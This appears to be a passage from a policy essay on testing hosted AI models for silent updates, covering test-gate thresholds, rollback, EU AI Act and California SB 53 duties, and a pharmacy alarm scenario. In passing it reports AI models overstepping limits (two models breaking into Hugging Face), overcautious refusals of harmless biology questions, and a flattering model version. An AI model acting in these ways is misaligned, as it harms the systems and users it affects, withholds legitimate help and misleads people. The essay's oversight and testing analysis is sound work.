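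This is thin evidence for the method. The paper gives examples but no pass rates, and most of the comparisons are between models with different names and sizes, which customers would expect to differ. The only possible sign of a silent update was a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. The researchers suspect a change in the infrastructure, but they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another, so chance explains the failure at least as well. No gate in the trial blocked a real release, so nobody knows how often such gates would stop good updates or let bad ones through.

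A gate also works only if the deployer controls when the change arrives. A company that pins a snapshot can test the new version while customers keep using the old one. If the company uses an alias, or the provider changes the serving layer behind a pinned name, the change is already live when the test runs. The test can then detect a problem but can't keep it from reaching customers, so the company needs a fallback ready, such as another model, a fixed reply or a person.

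### Where to set the gate

Chishti and colleagues chose their thresholds by intuition. They point out that strict thresholds cause false alarms and lenient ones hide regressions, but they don't quantify the tradeoff.

Suppose a category has 200 test runs. An acceptable version fails 3% of them on average and a bad update fails 8%.

| Block the update at | Acceptable version blocked | Bad update let through |
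|---|---|---|
| 9 failures or more | 15% | 2% |
| 11 failures or more | 4% | 7% |
| 13 failures or more | 0.8% | 18% |
| 15 failures or more | 0.1% | 36% |

The best row depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If 10 of every 100 updates are bad, tightening the gate from 13 failures to 11 blocks about three more good updates and one more bad one. This is worthwhile if missing a bad update is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a needless review. Tightening the gate again, to 9, blocks about ten more good updates but, on average, only half a bad one more, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 19 times as bad as a needless review. A shop that uses the model to write product descriptions would probably stop at 13, while a pharmacy might go down to 9. More testing makes the choice easier, because with 400 runs and a limit of 21 failures, both error rates fall to about 1%.

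Absolute requirements need care because they can block a model that hasn't changed. If the model breaks the JSON format once in 500 answers, a gate that requires perfect formatting over 200 runs will block it about a third of the time. The company could instead have its own software check the format and ask again after a failure, and then set a looser gate. Zero is a more sensible limit for security violations, but even after 300 runs without one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

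Abbas and colleagues suggest that a company weigh failures with a measurable financial cost, such as a wrongly issued refund, against the cost of review. For failures that can't defensibly be given a monetary value, such as a severe clinical error or a leak of sensitive personal data, they set a maximum probability that applies regardless of gains elsewhere. They add that the operator should not set these limits alone, because looser limits make more deployments look acceptable.

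### Retesting and rollback by developers

A developer knows when it is about to change something, so it can test the change before it affects anyone. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing every update on both a fixed set of questions and a fresh set that reflects new conditions. The fresh set shows whether the developer has preserved performance only on questions it already knew about.

They also propose counting how often the type of outcome differs between versions, for example whether the system answers, declines, passes the request to a person or authorises an action. This is a flip rate for decisions. If 12 of 1,000 requests change from "pass to a person" to "authorise a payment", the rate is only 1.2%, but someone should read all 12. The count misses changes in an answer's content, so the developer still has to grade the answers.

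A developer can roll back an update quickly only if it has kept the old weights, system prompt and settings available. It should also decide before release which results would trigger a rollback. Otherwise the people who made the update will have to judge the evidence against it under pressure.

A rollback can also do harm. If the update closed a security hole, rolling back reopens it, and it may be safer to restore only the part that caused the problem, such as a default setting. For customers who have already adapted their prompts to the new version, the rollback is a second change, so it needs a dated notice too.

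### What EU law requires after release

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, which include the hosted models in this record. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep their technical documentation, including evaluation results, up to date and give it to the authorities on request. They must also keep documentation up to date for companies that build on the model. This is the closest a deployer comes to a right to hear about changes, but the article sets no deadline for revising the documents and doesn't mention notice of individual updates.

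Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", have further duties. *Article 55* requires them to evaluate these models with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), its AI Office can now request documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require corrective measures and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that it can also have a model taken off the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked providers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

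The Act leaves the details to a voluntary code, which providers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that has signed it and offers a systemic-risk model commits to:

- run light, often automated, evaluations throughout the model's life, at trigger points it defines itself, such as a date or an amount of training
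- monitor the model after release
- send the AI Office an updated safety report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers this risk process far more demanding than current industry practice.

A signatory must also update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has "materially undermined" its case for the model's safety. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a full new assessment before releasing the change. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more computation per answer, so raising the default reasoning effort could count even if the weights stay the same. The Code sets no numerical threshold for "materially", so the signatory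 makes the first judgement.

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model may become its legal provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that when the original provider keeps developing its own model, the guidelines treat the result as part of the same model's life. An ordinary update therefore doesn't restart the legal process, but the provider has to revise the existing documents.

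These reports could give the AI Office much of the information that outsiders lack. They must describe the versions on the market and how their risks differ, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Updates need a change log with a version number and date. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

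Most of the changes that testers have found would probably not reach this level. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists the risks as cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. The flattering version of GPT-4o might have counted as a manipulation risk, but a word limit that slightly lowers a coding score would not count as any of these.

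### "Substantially modified" in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier" models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also use the report to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part.

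Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, but they must publish how they decide. This leaves them a lot of discretion. Still, anyone can see whether the published criteria are measurable, and outside testers can check the ones that are. Suppose a developer's criteria included a 10-point rise on a named hacking test. A tester who measured a 12-point rise after an unannounced update could ask why there was no report. The law also forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own framework.

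The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Worse code and refusals of harmless biology questions fall far short of this. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and members of the public can report them too. A lower test score doesn't qualify as a critical safety incident, which requires actual harm or, for example, a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

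### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can also settle in advance which changes a company may make. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them, and the agency reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application each time.

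The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk systems. Under *Recital 128*, a change that may affect a system's compliance normally makes it a new system, which needs a new assessment. *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that go on learning after release, if the provider specified the changes at the first assessment. These rules do not yet apply. Xinhua gives the new dates as December 2027 for certain high-risk systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

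A company that sells hospital software built on a hosted model could write a plan of this kind. The plan might allow the company to adopt a new snapshot or reword its prompts if the updated system passes a test on 500 stored cases, with a fixed limit on missed emergencies. A new medical use would need a new assessment.

Such a plan can't cover a silent update, because the software company neither planned nor tested it. To keep to the plan, the company would need either a pinned model snapshot and notice of changes to the serving layer, or a model that it runs itself.

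### The capability, drift and component triggers

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence. None of the rules above uses these triggers.

| Trigger | What would set it off | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | a large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | carry out a full re-evaluation |
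| Drift | behaviour on a large set of prompts moves past a calibrated limit | update the documentation |
| Component | a change to a part such as the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, reasoning budget or tokenizer | log and disclose it within a fixed period |

They treat numerical thresholds as illustrations and leave the calibration open, since it depends on which behaviours people care about.

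Past cases suggest how the triggers might work. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, it changed the reasoning budget, so the component trigger would have required it to disclose the change, which it did anyway. When Parasail moved a model to new hardware, the drift trigger might have gone off, although nothing suggests that users were worse off. Parasail would then have only had to add a line to its documentation. A jump in refusals of benign biology questions, like the one between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could set off the capability trigger and lead to a full re-evaluation, which seems excessive if a stricter filter was the only cause.

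All three might have missed the bug that discarded Claude's earlier reasoning. It arose by accident in how Claude Code handled resumed sessions, which is not among the listed components, and a drift test that used only fresh conversations would not have caught it.

Still, the triggers could support each other. A regulator has to trust the provider to log changes to its components, but outsiders can measure drift on their own. If they find a clear shift on a date when the provider logged no change, the regulator can ask the provider about that specific shift.

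### Legal protection for outside testers

Abraham and Bucknall also propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period. Abraham and Bucknall compare the safe harbour with existing protections in copyright, financial regulation and whistleblowing.

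Providers that have signed the European Commission's Code have already made similar commitments for systemic-risk models. They agree to give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable versions, the versions with the fewest safeguards, and the models' reasoning where it is available. They also agree not to train on the tests without permission and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing. Evaluators must meet conditions such as not deliberately disrupting the service. A provider can normally delay publication by at most 30 business days.

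These promises seem to protect only evaluators whom the provider has accepted under its own published criteria. A small team that sends daily questions from an ordinary account probably isn't covered. The safe harbour would help that team, but its non-commercial condition could exclude companies that sell test results, which are among the few that can afford large daily tests. It might be better to require testers to publish their methods and results, whoever pays for the work.

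### From an alarm to a decision

A hypothetical pharmacy chain in the EU runs its assistant on a pinned snapshot. The assistant is supposed to refer customers to a pharmacist when they ask about combining medicines. The company has written 400 test messages, set aside a random half, and sends the other 200 to the assistant every week. The assistant normally fails to make the referral for about 3% of the messages sent, and the company has set its alarm at 11 failures.

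1. **Alarm.** One week the assistant fails 17 times. An unchanged model would do this about once in 7,700 tests. The company starts sending all such questions straight to a pharmacist, because customers shouldn't have to wait for the investigation.
2. **Fresh items.** It sends the 200 messages it had put aside, and 15 fail. The problem is therefore not confined to the old messages. The second result is also a fairer estimate of its size, since results that set off an alarm tend to be extreme. The true failure rate is probably between 5% and 12%.
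3. **Question to the provider.** The company sends the request numbers, times and raw answers, and asks whether the filters, routing or default settings changed between the two dates. A precise question is harder to brush off than a complaint that the model has got worse. If the provider's documentation is out of date, the company can also report that to the AI Office, which has a channel for companies that build on others' models.
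4. **Full evaluation.** The company runs every category in its contract and compares the answers with its stored ones. A pharmacist reads the failures and finds that 12 of the 15 gave sound information without the referral, while three gave wrong advice.
5. **Action.** The company could add the referral with ordinary software, but that wouldn't correct the wrong advice. It keeps pharmacists on these questions until another snapshot or model has passed all the tests.

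The provider might reach a different decision from the same evidence. It may suggest a new prompt if one customer complains, but it should consider rolling back the update if twenty do. The AI Office is unlikely to open a case over one pharmacy's report. If many companies reported the same shift, the Office could ask the provider for information, then test the model itself, and order a fix only if the tests confirmed a breach.

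### Gaming, overload and rare harms

Once a law attaches consequences to a test, providers have a reason to do well on that test in particular. Abraham and Bucknall concede that a provider could optimise for the reference questions while its model drifts elsewhere. They suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified testers private ones, but admit this would only reduce the problem. Rotation can at least reveal the problem. If a model scores 97% on the familiar questions after every update while its score on new questions of equal difficulty falls to 90%, the familiar questions are no longer a good measure of its performance. Testers would need a steady supply of new questions, since the provider receives each one they use.

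Regulators may have too few staff to investigate every suspected change. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The log-probability tracker described earlier found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, or about 160 a year across its 189 endpoints. If each took one person two weeks to investigate, the work would occupy about seven people full-time, and most of the changes would probably be minor.

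Regulators should therefore leave small changes in a log and look only at changes that testers have confirmed on fresh items and that bear on a serious risk. But they can't rely entirely on providers to report these changes. Gao reports that after two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

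Cheap tests are also poor at finding rare, severe harms. Abbas and colleagues warn that a tiny average loss can be concentrated in those cases. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a daily test of 100 typical conversations will include one such case about every hundred days, while a service with a million such conversations a day will produce about a hundred cases daily. Testers can improve their odds by using many more high-risk situations than occur in normal use, but they have to think of those situations first. Finding the rest requires incident reports and monitoring of real use, and a regulator shouldn't accept a steady test score in place of either.

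Outside testers also need money. Free access under the European Commission's Code would remove the API bill for selected evaluators but would not cover their salaries. At the prices of the coding tests described earlier, a before-and-after comparison that can detect a 3-point fall costs $18,000 to $26,000. A public fund of about $1 million a year could pay the API costs of about fifty comparisons, which is too few to check every update but enough to follow up the most worrying alarms.
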